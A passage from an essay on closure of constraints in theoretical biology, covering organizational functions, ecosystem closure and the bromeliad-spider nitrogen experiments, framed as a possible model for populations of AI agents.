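# Closure without individuality: ecosystems as a model for populations of AI agents

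## What is a constraint, and when are constraints closed?

Closure of constraints is a concept in theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology. It applies to a system whose parts maintain one another, meaning that each part depends on some other part for its upkeep, and some other part depends on it. Living bodies are the usual example, but the concept isn't limited to them. In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani applied it to ecosystems, which raises a puzzle because it seems that parts can maintain one another without belonging to an individual. A pond might maintain itself and still not be an individual, let alone one that acts. The same puzzle arises for large groups of AI programs that supply one another with work, records and services. In both cases the answer depends on what it means for parts to maintain one another.

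### Processes and constraints

A process is any change that alters, uses up or produces something, such as a chemical reaction. A constraint is something that shapes a process but stays unchanged over the time the process takes. For example, a bacterium that feeds on lactose, the sugar in milk, splits it into two simpler sugars. The splitting is a process, and lactase, the enzyme that speeds it up, is a constraint on it. Such a reaction might take centuries without an enzyme, but lactase makes it fast enough to feed the cell. When the reaction ends, the enzyme has the same shape it had at the start.

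Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, state this as two conditions. Suppose a process turns A into B on a time scale τ. C is a constraint on that process at τ if B comes about differently with C than without it, and if the features of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process at τ. The time scale is the characteristic time of the process, which can be much shorter than its total duration. A bacterium in a steady stream of lactose may digest it for days, but the relevant time scale is the time it needs to digest a given quantity.

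On a shorter timescale than that, lactase does change, since it binds the sugar and then releases it. On a longer one, it falls apart. So a thing is a constraint only relative to a particular process and timescale. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, is an ingredient in a reaction it powers, because the reaction uses it up. But ATP is a constraint on the transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, because a full cycle of charging and discharging leaves it as it was.

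The heart seems to be a counterexample because it drives the blood, and so appears to change by giving up energy. Montévil and Mossio reply by separating the process from the constraint. The process is the conversion of chemical energy in the muscle cells into motion of the blood. The constraint is the architecture that steers this conversion (the contracting fibres, the shape of the chambers, the tissue that conducts the electrical signal), which is much the same after a beat as before. The reply is reasonable, but it shows that identifying a constraint requires a decision about how to describe the organ. Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, reports an objection of this kind from Cusimano and Sterner, who doubt that there is a single correct way to identify constraints. If they are right, whether a system counts as closed depends partly on the problem an investigator wants to solve.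 This is a minor worry for the heart, whose anatomy is well known, but a more serious one for systems where there is no agreement on how to list the parts.

### Why constraints have to wear out

A constraint must remain unchanged while it acts. If splitting a molecule of lactose permanently changed the enzyme lactase, lactase would be a reactant consumed by the reaction rather than a constraint on it.

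It matters just as much that constraints do not last. An inclined plane constrains a ball rolling down it, but the rolling does nothing to produce or preserve the plane, which lasts without it. Indestructible constraints could shape processes forever without any of them depending on another for its continued existence. Enzymes, however, decay, and the cell uses other constraints to replace them. Ribosomes, the cell's protein builders, assemble a new enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. The assembly does not use up the ribosome or the strand.

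This gives the relation from which closure is built. One constraint depends on another when the second shapes a process that repairs or replaces the first, or at least those features of the first that let it do its job. In the vocabulary of El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, the enzyme is the dependent constraint, and the ribosome and the messenger RNA are enabling ones. (Montévil and Mossio wrote "generative" for the same thing.)

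### The definition, and a loop of three

Dependences often run in a line: this needs that, which needs something else. Closure occurs when the line bends back on itself. In the definition that Montévil and Mossio's paper shares with Moreno and Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy*, also from 2015, a set of constraints is closed if two things hold for every constraint in it:

1. It depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
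2. At least one other constraint in the set depends on it.

Every member of the set therefore depends on another member and enables another. For closure in the strict sense, Montévil and Mossio also require that the set cannot be split into two closed sets. Otherwise, two bacteria that had never met would count as one closed system.

Three constraints in a bacterium illustrate closure. Ribosomes build proteins, including RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into messenger RNA. Some of that messenger RNA carries the instructions for the ribosomes' own proteins, and so guides the building of new ribosomes. Each of the three shapes a process that leaves it intact, but each eventually breaks down. If one disappears, the other two last only until their existing copies wear out.

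Montévil and Mossio draw the general case as a closed loop of three constraints, plus two others that interact with the loop but do not belong to it. One of these helps produce a member of the loop, but the loop does not produce it. For a bacterium in a laboratory, an example is the flask that holds the broth. The loop produces the other constraint, which contributes nothing to the loop. An example is an enzyme that leaks from the cell and breaks down a substance the cell never uses.

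A loop also has to span several time scales. Each constraint in it acts on one time scale and is made by some process on another. Suppose X acts over a minute, Y over an hour and Z over a day, and that X helps to make Y, Y helps to make Z, and Z helps to make X. Y is then made over a minute, Z over an hour and X over a day. Subtracting the time scale of making from the time scale of acting gives 59 minutes for Y, 23 hours for Z, and minus 23 hours and 59 minutes for X. These differences add up to zero, as they must in any such loop, because each time scale is added once and subtracted once. A closed loop therefore cannot consist only of slow processes that make fast-acting things, or only of fast processes that make slow-acting things. Both kinds of dependence occur in the body. For instance, cells quickly make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which then governs the slow hardening of bone.

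So nobody can observe closure at an instant. Montévil and Mossio say that describing it in an adult mammal requires considering timescales from fractions of a second to a substantial part of the animal's life.

The first condition requires a direct dependence, meaning that no later process settles the feature in question. Messenger RNA directly governs how many copies of a protein a cell makes, but it governs the protein's final folded shape only indirectly, because other proteins later determine that shape. Montévil and Mossio use the word "directly" to exclude looser partnerships. In their example, some members of a human group hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks depend on each other, but further steps lie between the hunt and the upkeep of the people, so the group presumably falls short of strict closure. Montévil and Mossio concede that they give no theoretical justification for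 requiring directness, and suggest only that a system as tightly integrated as an organism could not do without it. Relaxing the requirement would make many more systems count as closed, which matters a great deal for a population of separate organisms or programs.

Montévil and Mossio also use the term "closure" only for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in a description of the case. The heart and the lungs depend on each other, but only the whole set of organs is closed. Likewise, the loop of ribosome, polymerase and messenger RNA is part of a larger closed set that also includes the cell's membrane and DNA. When two organisms cannot live without each other, the largest set includes both, so closure alone does not reliably show where one individual ends and the next begins.

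### Open to matter and energy

A system with closed constraints produces those constraints itself, but it is not sealed. Matter and energy must pass through it, because repair takes work. Bich's example is glucose in a mammal. The sugar comes from outside as food, and the body burns it. The body itself produces the gut that absorbs the sugar, the vessels that distribute it, the transporters that let it into cells and the enzymes that break it down. Without food, the whole arrangement collapses, even if its constraints are closed.

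The closed set does not have to include every constraint that acts on a system. No organism makes the ground it stands on, and if every influence had to come from within, no system would be closed. Conditions that affect a system but that it neither produces nor controls are its boundary conditions. Sunlight, for example, is a boundary condition for a forest. Closure always holds relative to some set of boundary conditions, and a closed system can cease to exist when they change.

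### Why the water cycle does not count

Most cycles in nature are not closures, because a closure is a circle among the things that steer processes, not among the processes themselves. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, closure and inter-level causation in biological systems*, illustrate the difference with the water cycle. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back through rivers. Each stage is the raw material of the next. A cloud turns into rain; it does not shape how rain forms while staying unchanged itself. The things that steer the flow, chiefly the sun and the ground, come from outside the cycle.

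Some cases are harder to classify than this example. A river bed guides the water from day to day, but over centuries the water carves the bed, so the flow helps to make something that constrains it. Similarly, a candle flame's heat vaporises the wax and draws in the oxygen that keep it burning. Neither case counts as closure, because each is a single structure that sustains itself, and the definition requires at least two constraints that sustain each other.

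The philosopher Justin Garson raises the case of panic disorder, in which fear produces symptoms that produce more fear. He argues that if such a self-feeding loop is closed, the account is far too liberal. Bich replies that the panic is a loop of processes, and that the bodily structures that generate the fear and the symptoms do not depend on the panic for their existence. This seems right, but it assumes that repeated attacks do not help maintain the nerve circuits that set them off. If they did, the case would be harder to dismiss.

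### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between constraints and processes is a recent addition to an old line of thought. Kant wrote in 1790 that the parts of an organism "produce themselves together, one from the other", and advocates of closure regularly cite him as a forerunner. In 1967 the psychologist and biologist Jean Piaget connected this idea to thermodynamics. He argued that a living system is open to matter and energy, but that "if the system exists, then something like a closure intervenes" (quoted in Rubin, Roli and colleagues, *Genealogies of organizational closure*, 2026). A few years later Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described organisms as autopoietic, or self-making. Montévil and Mossio object that this left unclear what was closed and how the closure differed from any other causal circle. Robert Rosen partly answered this by distinguishing the material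 that goes into a change from whatever brings the change about, and by requiring that an organism produce everything of the latter kind within itself. Stuart Kauffman added the physics. An engine does work because its cylinder and piston channel the release of energy. Unlike an engine, an organism uses the work it does to build the structures that channel its energy. Montévil and Mossio place their own account at the intersection of Rosen's and Kauffman's. The term "closure" still has no settled meaning. Rubin and colleagues list eight notions of closure dating from 1952 to 2015, and complain that people regularly confuse organizational closure with feedback loops and recursive algorithms.

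### Functions without a designer

Closure also gives a way to say what a part is for. To say that the heart's function is to pump blood is to say more than that it does pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, and nobody takes that to be its function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, hold that a part has a function in a system if and only if three conditions are met:

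1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization exerts constraints under which the system produces and maintains the part.
3. The system is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it produces several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping keeps the body alive, the body builds and feeds the heart, and the body's many other organs contribute in other ways. A flame fails the third condition, because everything in it contributes to the same pattern. In 2009 this condition was needed to exclude flames, since Mossio and his co-authors then counted a flame as closed in a minimal sense. Under the later definition, a flame is not closed at all, and two constraints that maintain each other already contribute in different ways, so the third condition nearly follows from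 closure itself.

A part can have a function without being indispensable. Some systems survive the loss of a part by switching to another way of maintaining themselves, but the part still had a function in the old way. A part also doesn't have a function merely because it promotes itself. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, point out that a tumour is good at producing more of itself but does nothing for the organization that feeds it. Semen is a harder case for them because it has an obvious function but contributes to a different organism from the one that made it. They reply that the same organization can persist across generations, so semen helps to maintain it in the same sense as the heart does. How broadly "the same organization" can be defined in this way is open to dispute.

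Two older accounts of function compete with the organizational account. On the selected-effects account, a part's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve earlier instances of that part. This distinguishes functions from lucky accidents and makes sense of malfunction, but it makes function depend on ancestry, regardless of what the part does for the system now. On the causal-role account, a function is a part's contribution to some capacity of the larger system that an investigator wants to explain. This account concerns the present, but it counts too many things as functions, since almost anything contributes to some capacity. The organizational account takes from the first the idea that a function explains why the part is there, and from the second the focus on what the part does now.

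It also yields a standard by which a part can fail. A heart that stops pumping fails because the system that sustains hearts exists only as long as they pump. This standard applies even if nobody enforces it or is aware of it, so a system can contain functions without being an agent. From here on, "agent" on its own has the philosophical sense of an individual that modulates its interactions with its surroundings according to its own norms. An "AI agent" is software that uses an AI model to take actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. This is an engineering term, and the software may or may not be an agent in the philosophical sense. An "AI agent population" is many AI agents together with the tools, records and services through which they affect one another.

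## How can an ecosystem be closed?

An ecosystem is a community of living things together with the soil, water and air around them. Ecologists attribute functions to its parts as freely as physiologists do to organs. When they write that clover fixes nitrogen, bees pollinate and fungi rot wood, they mean that these are jobs the organisms do in the ecosystem. On the organizational account, a heart has its function because the body it helps to keep alive also builds and feeds it. Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani proposed in 2014 that clover, bees and fungi likewise have functions because each helps to maintain an ecosystem that maintains it.

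### Why the older accounts fit ecology badly

Ecologists use the word "function" in several ways. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* (Dussault and Bouchard, 2025) lists four, taken from the ecologist Kurt Jax: an interaction between organisms, the working of a whole ecosystem, the role of one part in that working, and a service to people. The 2014 proposal concerns roles. Roles are very important in research on how species diversity affects plant growth or nutrient recycling, because nobody can predict the effect of losing a species without knowing its role.

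The selected-effects account, on which a part's function is whatever led natural selection to preserve it, is hard to apply to roles of this kind. Bees visit flowers because doing so fed their ancestors. For pollination to be their function in a meadow, selection would have had to favour meadows with bees over meadows without them, but meadows don't reproduce. Most philosophers who have written on the subject, including Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani, reject the account for ecology on these grounds. Lean, in *Invasive Species and Natural Function in Ecology*, allows a few exceptions. A Malagasy orchid keeps its nectar at the bottom of a foot-long tube, and Morgan's sphinx moth has a proboscis long enough to reach it. The two depend on each other so heavily that selection might act on the pair. But in most partnerships one species depends more on the other, as when a tree relies on an insect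 that can live without it.

Dussault and Bouchard also object that selected-effects functions explain why a part is present, whereas ecologists mostly use roles to explain how an ecosystem reliably gets something done. This objection is a little awkward for the organizational account too, because Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues (2016), in *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems*, hold that a part's function helps explain why the part exists. They would presumably answer that what a part does now explains both why it exists and how the ecosystem gets something done.

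That left the causal-role account, which most philosophers of ecology had accepted by 2014. It is easy to apply, because it only involves choosing something the ecosystem can do and finding out what each part contributes. Lean's example is an experiment from the 1960s in which the ecologist Robert Paine removed the starfish *Pisaster* from rock pools. Mussels, its favourite prey, spread and crowded out the other species. So one role of the starfish is to keep the pools diverse.

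Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani think the causal-role account is too easy to apply. An investigator can just as well choose to study an ecosystem's capacity to collapse, and then anything that speeds the collapse has a function. Feral goats in Australia, another of Lean's examples, overgraze native plants, push rock wallabies out of their shelters and spread weeds through their dung. On the causal-role account, the goats have a function in turning the old ecosystem into a weedy one. Nunes-Neto and colleagues think this problem arises because the account lacks a norm. It describes the effects a part has without giving any sense in which the part ought to have them.

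Not everyone sees a problem here. Lean accepts that an invader can have a causal role in wrecking an ecosystem, and leaves it to people to decide which effects to resist. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) defends a similar tolerance, arguing that a functional description is good enough if it helps anyone understand the phenomenon. I think both sides have a point, because they use the word "function" for different purposes.

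Causal roles are enough to explain how goats change a hillside, but judging that the hillside has stopped working requires a standard. The organizational account bases this standard on the conditions under which the system and its parts continue to exist.

### What has a function

Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani define an ecological function as a "precise (differentiated) effect" that an "item of biodiversity" has by constraining how matter and energy move through an ecosystem. The item must do this as part of a closure of constraints in that ecosystem.

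As Nunes-Neto and colleagues restate the term, an item of biodiversity is a living entity or activity that takes part in at least one constraining action and so directly affects the ecosystem's maintenance. An item can be a species, but also a trait, an organism, a population or a functional group, which is a set of organisms that do the same job. One bee, the bees of a valley or all the valley's pollinators could each be an item, depending on the scale of the process in question.

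This flexibility is useful because a constraint has to outlast the process it shapes. A beetle population will outlast the rotting of a log, though a single beetle living in the log may not. In ecosystems, the constraint is often a population or group that handles matter in much the same way even as its members are replaced. Counting activities as constraints is harder to reconcile with the distinction between constraints and processes, since an activity looks like a process. It makes sense only if some pattern in the activity stays stable while other things change around it.

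### Three groups and a flow of carbon

The standard illustration is a minimal ecosystem with three functional groups: producers (plants), consumers (the animals that eat them), and decomposers (the organisms that break down dead matter). The process is the movement of carbon atoms, and each group narrows the paths those atoms can take.

A carbon atom in a molecule of carbon dioxide in the air could end up almost anywhere. When a plant absorbs the molecule and builds the atom into a sugar by photosynthesis, the atom becomes part of a leaf, a fruit or a root, and has far fewer possible next steps. If an animal eats the leaf, digestion channels some of the carbon into the animal's body. Decomposers break down dead animals, fallen leaves and twigs, releasing nutrients that plants can take up again. Plants, animals and decomposers also return carbon to the air through respiration, which releases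 carbon dioxide.

| Group | Enables | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Consumers, by providing food; decomposers, by shedding leaves and wood | Decomposers, for nutrients in the soil |
| Consumers | Decomposers, by leaving carcasses | Producers, for food; decomposers, because they feed the producers |
| Decomposers | Producers, by releasing nutrients | Producers and consumers, for dead matter |

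Every group is both enabling and dependent, as closure requires. Sunlight powers them all, but it is outside the closed set because none of them produces it.

The model follows carbon, but plants get their carbon from the air. They need the decomposers mostly for nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, which would otherwise stay in dead tissue. A full description would have to follow several elements at once, and the dependences might differ for each.

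To count as closed, an ecosystem must also differ from the water cycle, which is not closed because each stage is only the raw material of the next. Leaves likewise turn into deer and deer into soil. The difference must be that the eaten leaf is material the deer uses up, while the plant population remains, and its roots and machinery for photosynthesis go on directing carbon into new leaves. If the deer ate every plant, the plants would have been only material. The model therefore works only for populations that replace what they lose.

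The case for including consumers in the loop is the weakest. Plants and decomposers could form a loop without them, since fallen leaves would feed the decomposers. Consumers still have a function, even if they are not indispensable, because their carcasses add to the decomposers' food. The model is therefore a clearer example of mutual contribution than of mutual need.

Closure also requires directness, which seems to rule out Montévil and Mossio's hunters and cooks. An ecosystem seems to meet this requirement only on a looser reading of "directly" than the one suited to a cell. After a fungus releases nitrogen, a plant has to absorb it through its roots, carry it upward and build it into proteins before it can grow a new leaf, and the plant controls most of those steps itself.

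### Spiders in a bromeliad

The main example in the 2014 paper is a bromeliad and the spiders that live on it. Bromeliads are a family of plants, mostly from the American tropics, that includes the pineapple. Their leaves grow in a rosette that catches rain and debris, and in some species the rosette holds a standing pool called a tank. As Lean describes it, the spiders eat small insects, and nitrogen from their meals drops into the pool at the plant's base. The nitrogen sustains the plant, which in turn houses the spiders.

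The process here is the flow of nitrogen. The spiders constrain it by catching insects that would have carried their nitrogen elsewhere and leaving the remains on the plant. The plant constrains it by holding the water and giving the spiders somewhere to hunt. The insects need not belong to the closed set, because they arrive from outside and the spiders use them up, much as a mammal uses up its food.

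Romero, Mazzafera and colleagues (2006) measured half of this exchange in *Bromeliad-Living Spiders Improve Host Plant Nutrition and Growth*, though in a different kind of bromeliad. *Bromelia balansae* grows in the soil of South American savannas and forests, stands more than a metre tall and has thorny leaves. It has no tank and holds at most a few millilitres of rainwater. The jumping spider *Psecas chapoda* courts, mates, lays eggs and raises its young on the plant, and one plant can carry up to 20 spiders.

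Romero and colleagues used nitrogen-15, a rare heavy form of nitrogen, as a label to test whether the plant takes up nitrogen from the spiders. They grew yeast on it, fed the yeast to fruit flies and fed the flies to 17 female spiders in jars. Every two days for 48 days, they placed spider faeces in the rosettes of five greenhouse plants, the carcasses of eaten flies in five others and whole dead flies in another five. Five more plants served as controls.

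The calculation divides the extra nitrogen-15 in the leaves by the extra nitrogen-15 in what the plants received, which gives the share of the plants' nitrogen that came from that source. Nitrogen-15 made up 0.37% of the nitrogen atoms in the control plants, about 8.4% in the labelled faeces, and about 1.56% in the leaves of plants that received the faeces. The leaves were thus about 1.2 percentage points above the control plants and the faeces about 8.0 points above them, so 15% of the plants' nitrogen came from faeces. The same calculation gives 3% for carcasses and 6% for whole flies. Romero and colleagues add the figures for faeces and carcasses to get a total of 18% from the spiders.

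The comparison with whole flies shows that an insect that died on the plant would supply some nitrogen, but the spider's digestion makes it easier for the plant to use. So the spider shapes the flow of nitrogen as well as carrying food to the right place. The 18% is less certain as an estimate of what happens in the wild, because the experimenters decided how much debris each plant got, and because the total combines results from separate groups of plants. Romero and colleagues expect the natural share to be larger, since wild spiders also leave silk, dead eggs and shed skins, and their debris can build up for years.

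Their field experiment tested whether the spiders affect plant growth. The researchers set 32 potted plants on iron stands in a Brazilian forest for a year. Sixteen had their leaf tips touching wild bromeliads so that spiders could walk across, and they were soon colonized. The other sixteen stood apart, with sticky resin on the legs of their stands, and the researchers checked them every two weeks and removed any spiders. New leaves grew 15% longer on the plants with spiders. The length of mature leaves and the number of leaves did not differ significantly between the groups.

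Plant-eating insects did no detectable damage in either group, so the spiders were probably not helping by guarding the leaves. The leaves of plants with spiders also contained somewhat more naturally occurring nitrogen-15, which fits with an animal source. But resin stops anything that crawls, and only the colonized plants touched wild neighbours, so some of the difference may come from other small animals. Still, the two experiments together make a good case that the spiders feed the plant.

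They make a weaker case for mutual dependence. The plants without spiders survived the year, and Romero and colleagues conclude that the partnership may be optional for the plant. The evidence that the spider depends on the plant comes from observations of where it lives and breeds. The spider is also less dependent than it first appeared, since Gonçalves, Mercier and colleagues (2011) report that in some regions it also lives on pineapple plantations and on another bromeliad, *Aechmea distichantha*.

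Romero and colleagues also did not test the step that would close the loop, which is whether the longer leaves then benefit the spiders. For closure, the growth that the spiders feed has to help maintain the features that let the plant house spiders. This is plausible, since plants with leaves about 30 centimetres long carry up to two adult spiders, far fewer than the maximum, and bigger plants may well support more.

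Whether *Bromelia balansae* and its spiders form a closed system depends on how dependence is defined. If one constraint depends on another only when it would disappear without the other, the plant does not depend on its spiders, and the pair is not closed. If it is enough that the spiders contribute to the plant's repair or growth, the pair may well be closed. The organizational account is closer to the second definition, since it allows parts to have functions even when the system could survive without them. But under that definition, closure is easier to find and less informative about what would happen if a part were lost.

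Bacteria may be a third partner. Romero and colleagues found that the main nitrogen compound in the spiders' faeces is guanine, and that bacteria from the leaves and the soil can live on it. Goncalves, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014), in *Phyllosphere Bacteria Improve Animal Contribution to Plant Nutrition*, tested whether bacteria on the leaves help the plant by breaking down such compounds. Spider faeces supplied about 27% of the plant's nitrogen when the normal bacteria were present, and spider debris supplied about 11% when the researchers reduced them. Plants with their normal bacteria also grew 13% more. This makes the case more like the carbon model, with the bacteria as decomposers between the animal and the plant.

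The experiments show that one part of the proposed loop exists in a related plant, but they don't directly test the tank bromeliad of the 2014 paper. A pool might keep nutrients in reach for longer, and it houses many more organisms, any of which could feed the plant or compete with it for nitrogen. Lean's main objection is that even if the ecosystem on a single plant is closed, it might be an exception among ecosystems.

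### Fire, lightning and other things that are not alive

The 2014 definition covers only items of biodiversity, so it doesn't obviously include non-living things such as the pool in a tank bromeliad, a beaver's dam or the wax of a honeybee nest, although biologists readily say what these are for. In *The organizational approach of ecological systems*, Nunes-Neto, El-Hani and Lefevre (2018) set out to broaden the range of things that can have functions, and El-Hani and Nunes-Neto extended it to non-living items in 2020. A non-living thing can have an ecological function if it acts as a constraint within the closed organization, which means that the ecosystem must help to produce or control it, and it must help to maintain other constraints in the ecosystem.

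Some plants burn easily and regrow well after a fire. Where they dominate, they influence how often fires occur, and the fires create the conditions for their regrowth. Fire there is both dependent and enabling, so it can have a function. A fire that spreads from elsewhere through vegetation that does nothing to promote it is a boundary condition, because the forest did not help bring it about. This is true even though the fire may change the forest for a century and benefit some species.

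Lightning might start both fires, but they differ in whether the vegetation governs the pattern of burning. The pattern is also a better candidate for a constraint than any single fire, which ends within days and consumes what it touches. A pattern of fires every ten or twenty years can stay the same while generations of shrubs burn and regrow.

The other pair is bacteria and lightning, which both fix nitrogen. Most plants cannot use the nitrogen gas in the air until something converts it into another compound. Certain bacteria do this, many of them in or near the roots of plants that supply them with food. Lightning also does it, by heating the air. A plant can use nitrogen from either source, but on the organizational account only the bacteria have the function of fixing it. The bacteria depend on the ecosystem that their nitrogen helps to maintain, whereas the plants that use nitrogen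 from lightning do nothing to cause more lightning.

The rule is that anything a system does not control is a boundary condition for it, however important it is. Sunlight matters more to a forest than any species in it, but it has no function there. This makes more sense if a thing's function has to help explain why the thing is there, rather than just reflect its importance, because a forest's need for light does not explain why the sun is there.

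Dussault and Bouchard's rival account does not have this requirement. It says that something has a function in an ecosystem if it can make the ecosystem more likely to persist, so lightning and sunlight could both qualify. That usage may be more convenient for an ecologist working out where a forest's nitrogen comes from. Lean objects that the account does not require feedback from the system to the part. For instance, a mild local climate may help a community last even if the community has no effect on the climate. The organizational account does require this feedback, so two things with the same effect can differ in function.

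The rule is harder to apply than the examples suggest, because control comes in degrees. Advocates of the account would attribute a function to fire if living things control it at least to some extent, but almost any vegetation affects how a fire burns, if only by being fuel. It helps to require both that the plants alter the pattern of burning and that this pattern helps keep those plants in place.

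Whether fire has a function depends on which system is in question. Lean mentions the Australian tree *Melaleuca*, which has invaded the Florida Everglades, where it dries out the ground and promotes fires that shut out other plants. The tree itself is well adapted to fire. If a stand of *Melaleuca* forms a closed system, fire has a function in that system. For the marsh that the trees are replacing, the same fires are an outside disturbance. Both claims are consistent with the organizational account, but the account doesn't determine which of the two systems anyone should protect.

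El-Hani and Nunes-Neto also apply the idea to algae, clouds and climate. According to a hypothesis from 1987, algae in the sea give off a sulphur gas that helps clouds form, and the clouds affect the sunlight and temperature in which the algae live. If that is right, living things have some control over part of the water cycle, which on its own is only a chain of processes. A cloud would then be both a stage in that chain and an influence on the algae that helped form it. Climate scientists would have to determine whether clouds affect the algae strongly and regularly enough to close the loop, because this can't be settled by definition.

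### Why the effect must be specific

The 2014 definition requires a function to be a "precise (differentiated)" effect. Without that condition, any effect that benefits the ecosystem would count as a function. Nearly every plant in a forest casts some shade, holds some soil and adds some dead matter to the ground, so nearly every organism would have the same long list of functions. An ecologist who knew a species' functions could then predict almost nothing about what would change if it disappeared.

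Lean's version of the condition is that a part must have a causal profile distinct from those of the other parts. Rain does not have one. It makes plants grow and fungi reproduce, but it also washes away soil and drowns insects. It affects the whole system at once and in many ways, so its function would be hard to identify even if the ecosystem controlled it. The function of a nitrogen-fixing bacterium is much easier to identify, since the bacterium makes one scarce nutrient available.

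Dussault and Bouchard show why ecologists need this kind of precision. Ecologists group organisms by what their traits contribute to processes such as nutrient cycling or pollination. Organisms that contribute different things complement each other, while those that contribute the same thing may, under some conditions, be able to replace one another. If a meadow loses one of five similar pollinator species, the other four may make up for it, but if it loses its only nitrogen fixer, no other species there fixes nitrogen. Saying only that all six species are good for the meadow would hide this difference.

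Diversity itself is the hard case. A community with many species can be more stable than one with few, because when drought cuts back the most common grass, a drought-tolerant grass may do what it did. Each grass has a specific effect, but the stability comes from having several grasses that respond differently to the weather. Lean, citing Dussault and Bouchard among others, points out that in many proposed links between diversity and stability, the benefit comes from the populations together, and no single part has the role of providing it. Advocates of the organizational account are willing to widen the notion of a constraint so that a property of the whole community, such as its diversity, could count as one. They would then have to explain how such a property has a precise effect beyond the effects of the species in the community.

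## Are most ecosystems closed, or only small ones?

A bromeliad with its spiders and bacteria is one of the best candidates for closure in ecology. It is small, its inhabitants are fairly easy to list, and researchers can trace nitrogen from one to another. Forests, lakes and grasslands are much harder to study this way, and philosophers disagree about whether closure is common in them. Some critics think the organizational account sets too strict a standard for ecosystems, while others think the standard is so loose that even a gas leak might meet it.

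### Changing membership

Lean accepts that a bromeliad might be closed, but thinks closed ecosystems are rare and usually consist of a couple of populations living close together. One reason is that the parts of a larger ecosystem are hard to tell apart. A textbook diagram of a nutrient cycle might use a single box, labelled "decomposers", for a huge number of organisms doing different things in different places. Unless the box corresponds to something with an effect of its own, it makes little sense to ask what depends on it.

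The other reason concerns stability. Lean argues that treating an ecosystem as a closed unit requires a "strong commitment to equilibrium ecology", the view that the populations in a community keep one another's numbers in check. This view was prominent in the middle of the twentieth century. Its classic example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. If there are x rabbits and y foxes, the two populations change at these rates:

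- Rabbits: ax − bxy
- Foxes: cxy − dy

Here x is the number of rabbits, y is the number of foxes, and a, b, c and d are positive constants. Rabbits breed at the rate ax and foxes eat them at the rate bxy. Foxes multiply at the rate cxy, which depends on how often they catch rabbits, and die at the rate dy. When rabbits are plentiful, the foxes multiply until they have eaten so many rabbits that they begin to starve, and then the rabbits recover. The two populations cycle around a fixed point of d/c rabbits and a/b foxes. If interactions like this kept a whole community stable, and its species stayed in the same places, the community would be a lasting unit with definite limits.

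Non-equilibrium ecology instead holds that the species in a wood are there largely because they happened to arrive from somewhere else and haven't yet died out. The pattern of which species affect which changes as populations come and go, so there is no lasting organization for any of them to maintain. Lean cites evidence that many dry regions and tropical rainforests are far from equilibrium, but he regards it as an open question how many ecosystems are like this.

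Advocates of the organizational account reply that how species came together doesn't determine what they do afterwards. The dispute goes back to the ecologists Frederic Clements, who in 1916 compared plant communities to organisms, and Henry Gleason, who in 1926 described them as collections of species that arrive independently. But Gleason and his followers did not deny that species interact once they have settled. Seeds and bees might reach an island by separate accidents, and within a few generations the plants might depend on the bees for pollination and the bees on the plants for food.

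Recent theory also allows for this. The ecologist Mark Vellend explains communities by four processes: selection, random drift in numbers, the formation of new species, and dispersal from place to place. Non-equilibrium ecologists emphasize processes like dispersal and drift, but selection includes the effects that species in the same place have on one another.

The fox and rabbit model also supports the reply, though its advocates don't mention this. In the model, foxes die out without rabbits, but rabbits multiply without limit when there are no foxes. Since the rabbits don't depend on the foxes, the standard example of equilibrium is not a closed system. Conversely, two populations that need each other might fluctuate wildly from year to year and remain closed, as long as neither falls too low to support the other. Equilibrium and closure are therefore different properties, and the decline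 of equilibrium ecology doesn't count directly against closure.

Lean also says that ecosystems are rarely, if ever, closed systems. The advocates think he has misunderstood the word "closed". A closed set doesn't have to include everything that affects a system, so a forest could receive rain, seeds and migrating birds from elsewhere and still contain one. The advocates' minimal example is an autocatalytic set of two molecules that speed up each other's production. The two molecules form a closed set, even though everything else comes from outside. The advocates suggest that ecosystems are more like autocatalytic sets than like animals, since outside conditions determine much of what happens in them.

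These replies show that an open and changing ecosystem can be closed, but they don't show that many are. Turnover remains a problem because a constraint has to last long enough for the things it supports to support it in return. Suppose the trees in a wood take fifty years to replace themselves and depend throughout on fungi for nutrients, but the species of fungi change every ten years. If each new species does the same job, the fungi as a group are a stable constraint, and the loop survives. If the new species do something else, the loop breaks. Lean expects the overall pattern of effects to change along with the species, while the advocates expect some of it to persist. Ecologists would have to study a particular wood to find out which is true there.

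It is also unclear whether closure should become rarer in larger systems, as Lean expects. A pond might depend on leaves that blow in from the trees around it. If the system under study includes those trees, the leaves no longer come from outside. If the pond also helps maintain the trees, the larger system could be closed even though the pond alone is not. But a larger system has more steps between one part and the next, which makes it harder to say that any part depends directly on another.

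The advocates offer some larger candidates, such as stands of plants that exchange nutrients and affect one another's growth through underground fungi. Even the advocates call these difficult cases, because it is hard to say where one stand ends.

### Whether ecologists need closure

Ecologists may not need closure to explain what they want to explain. In *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, Odenbaugh (2018) argues that ecologists routinely attribute functions to the parts of an ecosystem but rarely provide evidence that its constraints are closed. He concludes that the causal-role account, which he calls the systemic capacity account, is enough to make sense of these attributions.

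Morrow notes in *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions* that ecologists disagree about whether ecosystems are real units with natural boundaries, but tend to agree about which species are pollinators, grazers or decomposers. That agreement would be surprising if they had to identify a closed system before they could identify a role.

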